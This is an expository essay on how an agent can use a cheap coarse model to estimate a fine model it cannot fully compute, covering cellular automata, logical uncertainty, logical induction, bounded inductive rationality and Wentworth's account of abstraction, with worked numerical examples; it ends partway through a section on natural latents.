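# Coarse Models as Estimates of Fine Models Too Costly to Compute

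## Models an agent holds but cannot compute

An agent, whether a person or a program, can hold a complete and correct model of a system and still be unable to predict what the system will do. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a small example. It runs on a grid of cells, each live or dead, each with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and all other live cells die. These rules are a complete model of the game, yet the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and the acorn, a pattern of seven, takes 5,206. Zwirn (2023) writes in *Explaining Emergence* that for some starting patterns, the only way to learn the state after 1,000 steps is to go through the 999 steps before it.

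An agent with no time to compute the 999 steps needs a faster way to form an expectation. It might track only the share of live cells in each region and use a rule of thumb for how that share changes. The detailed description is the agent's *fine model*. Its predictions follow from the rules and the starting state, but working them out in full takes more computation than the agent can do. The rule of thumb is a *coarse model* of the same system, with fewer variables or simpler rules, and the agent can run it.

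In much of science, researchers have a model they cannot compute. In a 1929 passage reproduced in University of Rochester lecture slides, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly leads to equations too complicated to solve. He therefore asked for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation.

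Ideally the two models would never disagree about anything the coarse one covers. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, went looking for coarse models of this ideal kind among cellular automata, the family of grid systems to which Life belongs. They group neighbouring cells into blocks and apply a function P that replaces each block with a single coarse cell, which throws information away. Write G for one step of the coarse model and F for the run of fine steps that it stands for. The coarse model is exact if, for every starting state a,

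P(F(a)) = G(P(a)).

In other words, running the fine model and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse model. Their example is a one-dimensional automaton, rule 128, in which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. The cells are divided into pairs, and a pair counts as black only if both its cells are black. After two fine steps, a pair is black exactly when it and the pairs on either side were black at the start. The pairs therefore also follow rule 128, with half as many cells and half as many steps.

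Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse models even for some automata that can emulate any computer. But they note that physicists mostly derive coarse models through approximations, many of them uncontrolled. With such a model, the two routes in the equation give different results, and an agent that cannot finish computing the fine route cannot tell how large the difference is.

### Too slow and uncomputable

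"Cannot compute" can mean that a computation takes too much work or that no algorithm can do it, and Life has examples of both. Computing the state after 1,000 steps is laborious, but anyone with enough patience can do it. Zwirn points out that no general algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, however long the algorithm runs. *Freezing, Bounded-Change and Convergent Cellular Automata* (2019) constructs a single automaton for which predicting the state at a given time is computable, but a question about which states it can ever reach is undecidable.

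A problem can be computable in principle but take too long to solve in practice. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, estimates that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take about 10^60 computational steps, which is finite but more than anyone will ever complete. He also retells a point that the logician Kurt Gödel made in a 1956 letter. A computer could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking all 2^n strings of that length, but if n is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before the search ends.

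An agent with two models has a practical reason to distinguish uncomputable questions, which no amount of computing can settle, from questions that are only slow to compute. More computing would bring the agent closer to the answer to a slow question, so it can sensibly ask how far its estimate still is from that answer.

Some models may be slow to compute however clever the algorithm. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* proves that two simple voting automata cannot be predicted much faster than by explicit simulation, unless the problem classes P and NC are the same. (P contains the problems that an ordinary computer solves in a time that grows moderately with their size; NC contains those that many processors working in parallel solve very much faster.) *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument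 to physics. Idealised billiard balls can imitate any computer, so an algorithm that accurately simulates every such system has to work step by step, even with extra processors.

These results are weaker than they may sound. Zwirn, who formally defines a process that allows no shortcut, says that two of the best-known candidates have not yet been proven to meet the definition. Liu and colleagues say that their own claims concern the worst case, so a fast method may handle most practical instances, and an approximate answer may be easy to compute even when the exact one is not. A coarse model can therefore still give a good estimate for a particular input, even if a theorem rules out fast exact answers for all inputs.

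### Knowing the rules without knowing what follows

Standard theories of knowledge have trouble describing this agent because they assume *logical omniscience*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) states this as the principle that an agent who knows something knows all of its consequences, and credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with identifying the problem in 1962. Aaronson gives a convincing counterexample: he knows the rules of chess but does not know whether White has a forced win. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four of the repairs logicians have proposed, including one that credits an agent only with knowing what its own algorithm can work out.

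Choosing between two models also requires degrees of belief, and the useful notion here is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, contrasts it with uncertainty about a coin toss, where one has to look at the coin to learn how it landed. Someone who knows exactly how a program searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may still not know whether the search will succeed, but can make progress on that question by thinking, without observing anything new.

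*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why no realistic agent can fully compute a detailed model of its world. It contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head, so he is uncertain only about which game he is playing. Emmy is an *embedded agent*: she is part of the world she models and smaller than it, so she has no room for a detailed copy of it. She might still know the true laws of physics, which can be short, and the true initial conditions, but be able to infer their consequences only very approximately.

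So Emmy needs models at several levels. Demski and Garrabrant picture her with a number of probabilistic models that describe the same world with different accuracy. Because her processing power is limited, she has to use mostly the less accurate ones and decide when to switch to a better one. The levels don't line up neatly, so she also has to translate between a description in terms of tables and chairs and one in terms of atoms. The levels may also contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, because everybody understands that a high-level model is an approximation, or it may mean that one of the levels is seriously wrong and Emmy should revise it. Demski and Garrabrant, who call their work an informal survey of obstacles, give no test for telling which kind of contradiction she has found.

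### Credit for a hypothesis with unknown consequences

One might expect ordinary learning from evidence to sort this out. Bayes' rule gives the credence that an agent should have in a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e:

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e).

P(e|h) is the probability of the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true. A hypothesis gains credence if it made the evidence likely and loses credence otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant object that an agent that cannot work out what h implies has no value for P(e|h), and so cannot tell how much to raise or lower its credence in h.

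An agent that cannot compute a model's predictions may fail to update on evidence that supports or refutes the model. Suppose the agent gives credence 1/2 to a deterministic fine model h, which either implies e or rules it out, and 1/2 to a rival on which e has probability 1/2. The agent then observes e. If h implies e, the agent's credence in h should rise to 2/3. If h rules e out, its credence in h should drop to zero. An agent that has not finished the computation, and thinks the two cases equally likely, uses 1/2 for P(e|h), so its credence in h stays at 1/2.

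Averaging over unknown consequences is what an uncertain reasoner should do, so the agent arguably did nothing wrong, but this leaves open where the 1/2 came from. Demski and Garrabrant consider the obvious proposal of starting with probabilities over mathematical statements and updating them as the agent proves things. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. The agent therefore starts with no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs swing wildly as proofs come in. They allow an exception when the subject is restricted and the starting point is carefully chosen. They also observe that human mathematicians seem to handle uncertainty about mathematics about as well as any other kind, so there is presumably a good way to do it, even if theory does not yet describe it.

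### Splitting a disagreement

Working scientists do not wait for the theory. They compare a model with the world by using the best estimate of its prediction that they can get, and that estimate has an error of its own. A little bookkeeping shows what this does to a disagreement between levels. Let c be the coarse model's prediction, f the exact prediction of the fine model, f' the estimate of f that the agent has managed to compute, and y what actually happens. Then

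c − f' = (c − y) + (y − f) + (f − f').

The left side is the disagreement that the agent sees. On the right, c − y is the error of the coarse model. The gap y − f is the *model error* of the fine model, which would remain even with unlimited computing. The gap f − f' is the *computation error*, and it would vanish if the agent finished the run. (The signs do not matter much here.)

Now some numbers. The coarse model gives 10, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The fine estimate is 16, with a standard deviation of 1 for model error and 5 for computation error. Assume that all three errors are independent and unbiased. Variances then add, so the fine estimate has a variance of 1 + 25 = 26, against 4 for the coarse prediction. The standard way to combine two such figures is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

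(10/4 + 16/26) / (1/4 + 1/26) ≈ 10.8.

The agent should expect something close to the coarse answer, even though its fine model is, as a model, twice as accurate. Suppose it then finishes the run, and the exact output also turns out to be 16. The fine variance falls from 26 to 1, and the combined figure becomes

(10/4 + 16/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 14.8.

The fine model has not changed at all between the two calculations. Only the amount of computing has.

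Before the run is finished, the agent's best guess about the fine model's output f under the same assumptions is 11, even though its direct estimate is 16. The best guess is lower because it also uses the coarse prediction, which in this example is a more accurate estimate of f. The coarse prediction differs from f by the two model errors, whose combined variance is 4 + 1 = 5, whereas the direct estimate has a variance of 25.

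The numbers also help distinguish harmless contradictions from serious ones. Before the run finishes, gaps between c and f' should have a standard deviation of about 5.5 (the square root of 30), so a gap of 6 is ordinary. Once the run is finished, the standard deviation should be only about 2.2, and a gap of 6 is more than two and a half standard deviations. An agent that finds such a gap after the run should probably doubt one of its models, or its error figures, before it settles on 14.8.

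The outcome alone doesn't show how much of the fine estimate's error came from the model and how much from the computation. Suppose y turns out to be 11. The coarse model was off by 1 and the fine estimate by 5, but that 5 could be entirely model error (if f was 16) or entirely computation error (if f was 11). An agent confident in its figures of 1 for model error and 5 for computation error would attribute nearly all of the miss to computation and keep the fine model, while an agent with other figures might reject it.

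The agent rarely knows the standard deviation of the computation error, assumed here to be 5. If it were 1, the combined prediction before finishing would be 14.0; if it were 10, the prediction would be 10.2. The prediction can therefore move across most of the distance between the two models depending on the error assumed for a calculation nobody has completed. It is also doubtful that the models' errors are independent, because people often tune a coarse model to the output of a fine one, and the two then share mistakes. A computation that stops early may also err in the same direction every time.

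There are three main views on what the agent should do instead. The first is that the agent should trust a coarse model according to its record of past predictions. Logical induction develops this idea for beliefs about mathematics. The second is that a coarse model is right about a limited set of questions, and the agent should rely on it only for those. The third is that choosing a level is a decision about how much to compute, so the agent should run the fine model further only when a better answer would be worth the extra computation.

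## First view: trust follows the record of past predictions

An agent that doesn't know how far an unfinished calculation is from the exact answer may still know how similar calculations turned out. If it has used a rule of thumb on two hundred Life patterns and later finished the run for each, it knows how well the rule works on such patterns, even if it doesn't know why. The first view uses records like this by treating each model as a bettor that wins money when it predicts well. The more money a model has, the more it influences the agent's beliefs. Nobody has to specify a standard deviation for the computation error in advance, because a model that is overconfident in its unfinished calculations loses money and therefore influence.

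A betting market is a roundabout way to get a probability, so it is worth seeing why the direct ways fail.

### Why the direct ways fail

In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before computing the digit. The philosopher Ian Hacking and others proposed enforcing the rule only after the reasoner has proved the implication. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the reasoner should believe before the proof.

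The incompleteness theorem rules out any program that computes the coherent probabilities. Suppose such a program existed, and gave probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every sentence that arithmetic refutes. Gödel's method of self-reference lets us write a sentence χ that means "the program gives χ a probability below 1/2". The program eventually outputs a number for χ, and arithmetic can prove what that number is by tracing the run. If the number is below 1/2, then χ is a theorem and should have received 1. If it is 1/2 or more, then arithmetic refutes χ, which should have received 0.

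Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that an inductive logic's probabilities can be impossible to define in arithmetic, let alone compute. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic whose language was rich enough for science and whose probabilities were accessible, ideally computable. A well-known framework from 1982 gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula does that. When Mercier and colleagues weaken the framework so that it depends on what can be proved in arithmetic, the probabilities become definable but still not computable.

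An agent might accept imperfect starting probabilities and correct them by Bayes' rule whenever it finds a proof. Demski and Garrabrant objected that this makes the agent's beliefs swing wildly, and a small calculation shows how it can. Let φ be a conjecture that the agent puts at even odds, and suppose it treats every sentence it has not examined as an independent coin toss. It then proves "if φ, then ψ", where ψ is some unrelated sentence. Bayes' rule removes the cases in which φ is true and ψ is false. These are half of the cases in which φ is true, so the odds on φ fall from 1:1 to 1:2. But ψ may be a theorem in its own right, and since every sentence implies a theorem, the proof would then give no evidence about φ.

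Ten such proofs, each with a new ψ, take the odds to 1:1,024. Ten proofs of the form "if not φ, then ψ" then bring them back to 1:1. Arithmetic never runs out of new theorems, so an unlucky order of proofs can keep the agent's belief in φ moving up and down for ever.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction requires that nobody with limited computing power can keep making money by betting against a reasoner's beliefs. The beliefs don't have to be coherent from the start. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a compact version of the definitions.

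Proofs come from a *deductive process*, a program that adds to a list of proved sentences each day, where a day is one round of reasoning. D_n is the list on day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The process is slow, so the reasoner must predict what it will prove before it does.

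On each day n, the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. This is both the reasoner's probability for φ and the dollar price of a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at these prices.

A *trader* is a program that places orders based on the history of prices, including today's. It must compute its strategy for day n in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. One simple trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

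A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader could lose everything it spends before the proof appears, but that amount is limited. After the proof appears, the trader gains 50 cents every day.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. *Logical Induction* gives the example of two unprovable sentences, φ and ψ, where "φ or ψ" is a theorem. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences must be true. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the published theorems still allow.

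The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A reasoner that meets it is a *logical inductor*. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

The construction in *Logical Induction* has three parts. The Budgeter scales back any trader's orders so that the trader stays within a fixed budget. The TradingFirm combines these budgeted traders into a single trader, adding more of them each day, so that the pool would exploit the market if any one of them could. The MarketMaker then computes how the pool will trade and sets prices at which the pool has nothing to gain. Because the pool cannot exploit these prices, no individual trader can exploit them either.

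Such prices might not exist. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price. The definition avoids this problem by requiring orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, extends this from one price to all prices together.

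### Betting on a digit of π

*Logical Induction* uses the example of digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Let φ_n be the sentence that the nth digit in this series is a 7. Writing φ_n down takes little time, but the reasoner has to assign it a probability long before anyone can check it.

Suppose the reasoner usually priced these sentences at 7 cents. A trader could buy one share of each. A thousand shares would cost $70, and if sevens turn up a tenth of the time, about a hundred of them would eventually pay $1 each, for a profit of $30. At 13 cents the trader would sell, take in $130 and owe about $100. The price can only settle near 10 cents. Symbolically,

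P_n(φ_n) → 0.1 as n grows.

The theorem behind this assumes that no rule available to the traders picks out a subset of the positions where sevens are more or less common than a tenth. Nobody has proved that for π, though it looks likely. The prices for the other nine digits also settle near 10%, and the sum of the ten prices for each position approaches 1. Much later, the deductive process proves which digit is there, and the price of each sentence about it goes to 0 or 1.

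### Coarse and fine models as traders

For example, let φ_n be the statement that the nth starting pattern in some list of Life patterns has more than 100 live cells after 2^n steps. No trader has time to simulate all 2^n steps directly, because 2^n grows faster than any fixed power of n. Traders therefore cannot base their trades on a finished run of the fine model.

The fine model can enter the market as an unfinished run. A truncated-run trader applies the true rules for, say, n² steps, looks at the resulting pattern, and bets on how many cells will be alive at the end. A coarse-model trader puts the density of live cells into its rule of thumb and gets a probability. Each trader buys when the price is below its own estimate and sells when the price is above it. The deductive process eventually finishes every run, and the shares then pay out.

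A simplified market shows how successful bettors gain influence over the price. Each bettor stakes all their money on every question, split between yes and no in proportion to their probabilities. The price of a yes share is then the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. If the coarse model and the truncated run each start with $50 and always give yes probabilities of 70% and 40%, the first price is 55 cents. If the answer is yes, the coarse model then has about $64 and the truncated run $36. After ten such questions, seven with the answer yes, they have about $86 and $14, and the price is 66 cents. A logical inductor sets its prices by the more complicated method above, but there too a trader that keeps losing runs out of budget.

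A third trader might follow the coarse model on crowded patterns and the truncated run on sparse ones. If this earns more than relying on either one alone, prices will come to reflect it.

The shares pay according to what the fine model would output if somebody finished the run. The market therefore scores the coarse model as an estimate of f, the exact fine prediction, not of y, the actual outcome. These bets can't reveal whether the fine model is wrong about the world. *Logical Induction* deliberately covers only logical uncertainty, but it proves that conditioning a logical inductor on new axioms produces another logical inductor, which offers one way to bring in observations.

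### What the theorems guarantee

Most of the proofs have the same shape: if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could make money from the lapse. Convergence is the simplest case. For every sentence φ, the limit

P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ)

exists. If the price kept dropping below some level p and climbing back above p + ε, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least ε each time. A logical inductor therefore cannot swing for ever in the way that the agent with the naive starting assignment could. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

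A program could reach correct limits just by waiting for proofs, so the more interesting results concern what happens before then. Take a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on that some program can write down in polynomial time, however hard they are to prove. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1.

The nth theorem may have no proof until day f(n), where f can grow arbitrarily fast, but for large enough n the probability assigned to it is already near 1 on day n. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures, which often came without proofs, because so many earlier ones had turned out to be true.

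The best argument for the first view is that a reasoner can learn to trust a coarse model from its record. Suppose the model can quickly answer a series of questions about a slow computation, and its answers are always right. The reasoner will come to believe those answers without finishing the runs or having a general proof that the model is exact. It can also learn partial regularities. If exactly three of every seven related sentences are true, the probabilities it assigns to the seven will come to add up to about 3, even while it cannot tell which three are true.

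Calibration takes a little more notation. Let T(φ_i) be 1 if φ_i is a theorem and 0 if arithmetic refutes it, and let the weights w_i, each between 0 and 1, pick out the days of interest, such as those when the price was about 80%. The weights have to add up to infinity, and the traders must be able to compute them from the prices. The average bias on those days is

Σ w_i (P_i(φ_i) − T(φ_i)) / Σ w_i.

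If this average converges as the days go on, it converges to 0. So if the fraction of true sentences among those given probabilities near 80% converges, it converges to about 80%.

If the rate never stabilises, the theorem promises only that the average bias keeps returning close to 0. *Logical Induction* constructs a nasty case in which sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and everything in a block depends on the parity of one unpredictable digit. The right price is 50%, but a reasoner that posts it may find that the last billion sentences were all true. Its record looks dreadful although it did nothing wrong. (The guarantee is stronger where answers to earlier questions arrive before the next prediction is due.)

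A final group of theorems concerns the reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs. Write E_n for its expectation on day n and f(n) for some later day. Then the difference between

P_n(φ_n) and E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n))

goes to 0. The reasoner's present belief already equals what it expects to believe after more thought. A related theorem says, roughly, that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If the reasoner learned that it would later consider φ more than 95% likely, it would consider φ at least about 95% likely now. Likewise, if an agent partway through a fine run expects the finished run to move its estimate to 11, its estimate should already be 11, whatever value the unfinished run has given so far. The theorem doesn't settle whether finishing the run is worth the computation.

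### No promise about any particular day

All of these theorems describe what happens eventually. "Timely" learning means that for every margin ε there is a day N after which the price stays within ε of the right value. The definition puts no limit on N, and *Logical Induction* states that its convergence bounds are poor.

"Logical Induction" proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Every price could be set to zero on day 23, for instance, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a finite number of bad days. Any finite list of prices, however inaccurate, could therefore be the opening stretch of a logical inductor. An agent deciding whether to believe its coarse model today gets no assurance from learning that its beliefs satisfy the logical induction criterion.

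Later work has not obviously closed the gap. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two improvements that the theory needs: upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do, and usable estimates of how much computation it needs for a task. There is some progress on rates for a neighbouring method, Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers all computable patterns and favours simple ones. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) bounds its errors on the parts of a sequence that follow a computable pattern, such as every second bit repeating the one before. But the bounds grow exponentially with the complexity of the pattern, and whether polynomial ones hold is unknown. (Methods that weight a fixed list of forecasters do have guarantees for finite numbers of rounds, though only relative to the best forecaster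 on the list.)

The algorithm also takes a long time to run. It has to simulate an ever-growing number of traders and find prices that satisfy all of them at once, so it is poorly suited to an agent that uses a coarse model because it lacks computing power. It also cannot direct its effort to the one sentence on which a decision depends.

*Logical Induction* admits all this and calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The defence is that the criterion describes good reasoning, and the algorithm proves that the criterion can be met. The criterion is modelled on the *Dutch book* argument, which says that a rational person's odds should never let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. The classic version is unfair to limited reasoners, because a bookmaker can beat them just by knowing a theorem they don't. Restricting the bookmaker to polynomial-time strategies removes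 the unfairness.

The paper lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner about logic. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them, computability and resistance to practical exploitation, and ten more followed. One of the missing properties is becoming certain of a general law after seeing all of its instances. Its absence is unavoidable because, as Sawin and Demski proved in 2013, no computable method can combine this property with an open mind about unproved sentences and a weak form of coherence.

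The defence is good but limited. Deriving ten properties from one requirement is evidence that the requirement is about the right thing, and *Logical Induction* rightly notes that Solomonoff induction is a useful standard although nobody can compute it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as "one answer" to the problem of logical uncertainty. But every finite record satisfies the requirement, so an agent cannot use it to judge which of two models has done better so far. The agent can still let models bet against each other, but it then needs some other reason to think that its own small market has run for long enough.

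### From sentences to decisions

Prices on sentences do not translate easily into actions. To choose between A and B, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took each of them. If it takes B, nobody finds out what reward A would have given, so there is no clear way to settle a bet about A. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid such bets in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces a series of decisions, picks an option each time, and learns only the reward it gets, a number between 0 and 1.

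Hypotheses take the place of traders. In every round, a hypothesis names an option and a reward to expect from it, which the paper calls its promise. The agent also estimates its own reward, and these estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it has tested the hypothesis by choosing the options it named, and the total by which rewards fall short of promises in those tests grows without limit.

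Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to π as well. In round t the agent can take as its reward either the 2^t-th binary digit of π or a known amount x_t. One hypothesis always recommends taking x_t and predicts a reward of exactly x_t. Its predictions are always correct, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x_t. Other hypotheses recommend taking the digit and predict a reward slightly less than 1/2. If the digits are unpredictable to the agent, the digit's average reward supports those predictions too, so the estimate must approach at least 1/2. The agent's rewards must also be at least as high as its estimates on average, so it must nearly always take the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the known amount when x_t is above 1/2.

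Their algorithm builds such an agent by running an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth, and the highest bidder determines what the agent does. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose an engineer has to choose a design every week. A truncated fine simulation recommends one design and promises 0.9, while a coarse model recommends another and promises 0.7. The simulation wins the auction, the design earns 0.5, and the simulation's wealth falls by 0.4. After enough weeks like this, the simulation has too little wealth to outbid the coarse model. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so a method that failed early can always get another test.

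For an agent with two levels of model, this changes what the record measures. The reward depends on what happens in the world, so a hypothesis based on the fine model is penalized for both its model error and its computation error. That is closer to what the engineer cares about, although the auction does not show which error caused a bad week. Testing is also more expensive than in a market of sentences, because the engineer has to build the simulation's designs to find out whether they perform as well as it predicts.

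The theory handles some cases in which the world contains a prediction of the agent. One option might give a reward of 1/2, and another might give a reward of 1 only if the agent's program would choose the first. An agent that knew every consequence of its beliefs would know its own choice in advance, and would then have reason to make the other one. The bounded agent learns to take the 1/2. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), from a related line of work, handles such self-reference by giving the predictor a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. This does not help an agent whose problem is limited computing power.

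The auction needs much less computation. If all the hypotheses run within some time limit, the agent generally needs longer, but only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. It still behaves well only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory that gives practical odds on a single open problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, "cannot exist". They leave open whether their agents can also have the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor, and whether the theory can help to build better systems in practice.

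## Second view: a coarse model is right about a limited set of questions

According to the second view, a coarse model agrees with the fine model on a certain class of questions, and the agent should rely on it for those and ignore it on the rest. For example, a street map of New York is useful for finding the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum, and its distances are no less trustworthy because it leaves out potholes. In the market and the auction, a coarse model competes on every question that comes up, which seems wrong for some coarse models.

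John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, argues for this view in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. He starts from the fact that an embedded agent's map has to be smaller than the territory, so it must leave something out. He uses "abstraction" to mean throwing out information while keeping the ability to predict some aspects of the system reliably. Someone who replaces the particles of a gas with their number and average energy can still predict the pressure very precisely. Most abstractions are fuzzier than the ones in mathematics. For example, an engineer who treats a few transistors as a logic gate counts both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as zero, and electrical noise occasionally makes the gate's output wrong.

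In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured rather than how a mind is organised. If so, the system being modelled determines the set of questions a coarse model can safely answer. A good track record is only evidence about the limits of that set.

### Dropping only what does not matter far away

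Wentworth gives a sharper definition in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*. Astronomers treat a distant star as a point with a mass, a position and a momentum, because the churning of its plasma makes almost no difference far away. Let X be all the detailed variables of one part of a system, S a summary computed from X, and Y some variables elsewhere. The summary is good enough for questions about Y if

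P(Y|X) = P(Y|S).

Y is independent of the discarded detail given S, so once the agent knows S, the detail does not help it predict Y.

Suppose ten switches in a row are each set on or off by the toss of a fair coin. Every switch that is on draws the same current, and a meter shows the total with some noise. The tenth switch also controls a lamp. The coarse model keeps only S, the number of switches that are on. If S is 7, knowing which seven are on doesn't help predict the meter reading, so S is enough for that purpose. But S gives only a 70% chance that the lamp is lit, whereas the state of the tenth switch determines whether it is.

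The 70% is correct, since the lamp is lit in 70% of the rows with seven switches on. But the fine model's answer is yes or no, so whether the lamp is lit falls outside the set of questions the coarse model is right about.

With gravity the boundary is gradual. Put two equal stars one unit either side of their common centre, and let the coarse model replace them with a single point at the centre that has their combined mass. For an object at distance d from the centre, on the line through both stars, the exact pull is

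1/(d − 1)² + 1/(d + 1)²,

in units where one star pulls with strength 1 from one unit away. The coarse pull is 2/d². At a distance of 100 the coarse figure is too low by 0.03%, and at 10 by about 3%. At a distance of 2, the exact pull is 1.11 and the coarse one 0.5. There is no particular distance at which the coarse model breaks. Where the class ends depends on how much error the agent can put up with.

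Wentworth also describes a check in three steps. An astronomer has detailed data on one star and wants to know what they imply about another. She works out the first star's mass, position and momentum, uses the coarse model to predict the same quantities for the second star, and adjusts her detailed picture of the second star accordingly. If the coarse model is valid, she ends up with the same beliefs as if she had reasoned directly from one star's details to the other's. The check fails if solar flares on one star help to predict flares on the other even after she has accounted for the summary. (Flares that match by coincidence are harmless, just as two dice sometimes land on the same number.)

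This condition can be stricter than an agent needs. In Wentworth's example, a coarse model describes one of two identical programs as an agent maximising some objective and ignores its code. The condition fails because the ignored code still gives information about the other program. Wentworth can't yet say why this should matter if the outcome depends only on the programs' outputs. Independence guards against errors on every question that connects the two parts, including questions nobody will ask. The agent could instead require agreement on a single question, but Wentworth points out that it might as well compute that answer directly.

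### Whether there is anything to contradict

A commenter on that post argued that Wentworth could not keep logical uncertainty out of the subject. The commenter quoted an older discussion of a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of several chutes. A computer has the machine's design and the laws of physics, but the calculation is far too hard for it. If it instead uses a simplified folk physics to get a probability for each chute, it has in effect found a way to handle logical uncertainty.

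Wentworth replied that people mostly use abstraction in a different situation, familiar from statistical mechanics, where they have only a summary to start with. For example, someone who hears that there is a tree over there doesn't know its species, its size or how its branches are arranged, and someone who runs a Python script usually has no idea what the transistors are doing.

The reader accepted this but still defended part of the point. People model each other as agents with goals even when they know low-level facts that contradict such a model. The agent model may even give more confident predictions than the best use of all the information would. The model and its benefits are the same whether the modeller never had the contradictory facts, which puts the case with statistical mechanics, or had them and threw them away, which one could call logical uncertainty.

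Wentworth argues that the low-level facts don't contradict the agent model, so there was "never any contradictory information to throw away in the first place". In his view, the model is valid only for some questions, and on those it matches the low-level predictions.

An agent that has the rules of Life and a starting pattern is in the reader's situation and not in Wentworth's. It has every low-level fact and lacks only the time to compute. His last reply still applies to it, though, and has a surprisingly definite consequence. If the question is in the class, the coarse prediction c equals the exact fine prediction f, so the whole gap between c and the unfinished estimate f' is computation error. With a coarse prediction of 10 and an unfinished estimate of 16, the agent should conclude that the finished run would give 10. If the question is outside the class, the 10 has no special standing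 and the agent should go by the 16. In neither case should it settle on a compromise such as 10.8. (Agreement between the levels doesn't make either of them true. If the fine model is wrong about the world, the coarse one is wrong by the same amount.)

This assumes that the agent knows whether the question is in the class. If it is only 80% sure, its expectation is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2, before it considers what the size of the gap suggests. It is averaging again, and it needs some basis for the weights. The reader's worry therefore remains in a different form, because the agent can be uncertain whether it faces a contradiction even if it doesn't, and more computing could settle that.

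### Tests of a coarse level

Several research groups have tried to define when a coarse description can stand on its own. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. Her latent Λ has to meet two conditions:

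- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- *Redundancy*: Alice could work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

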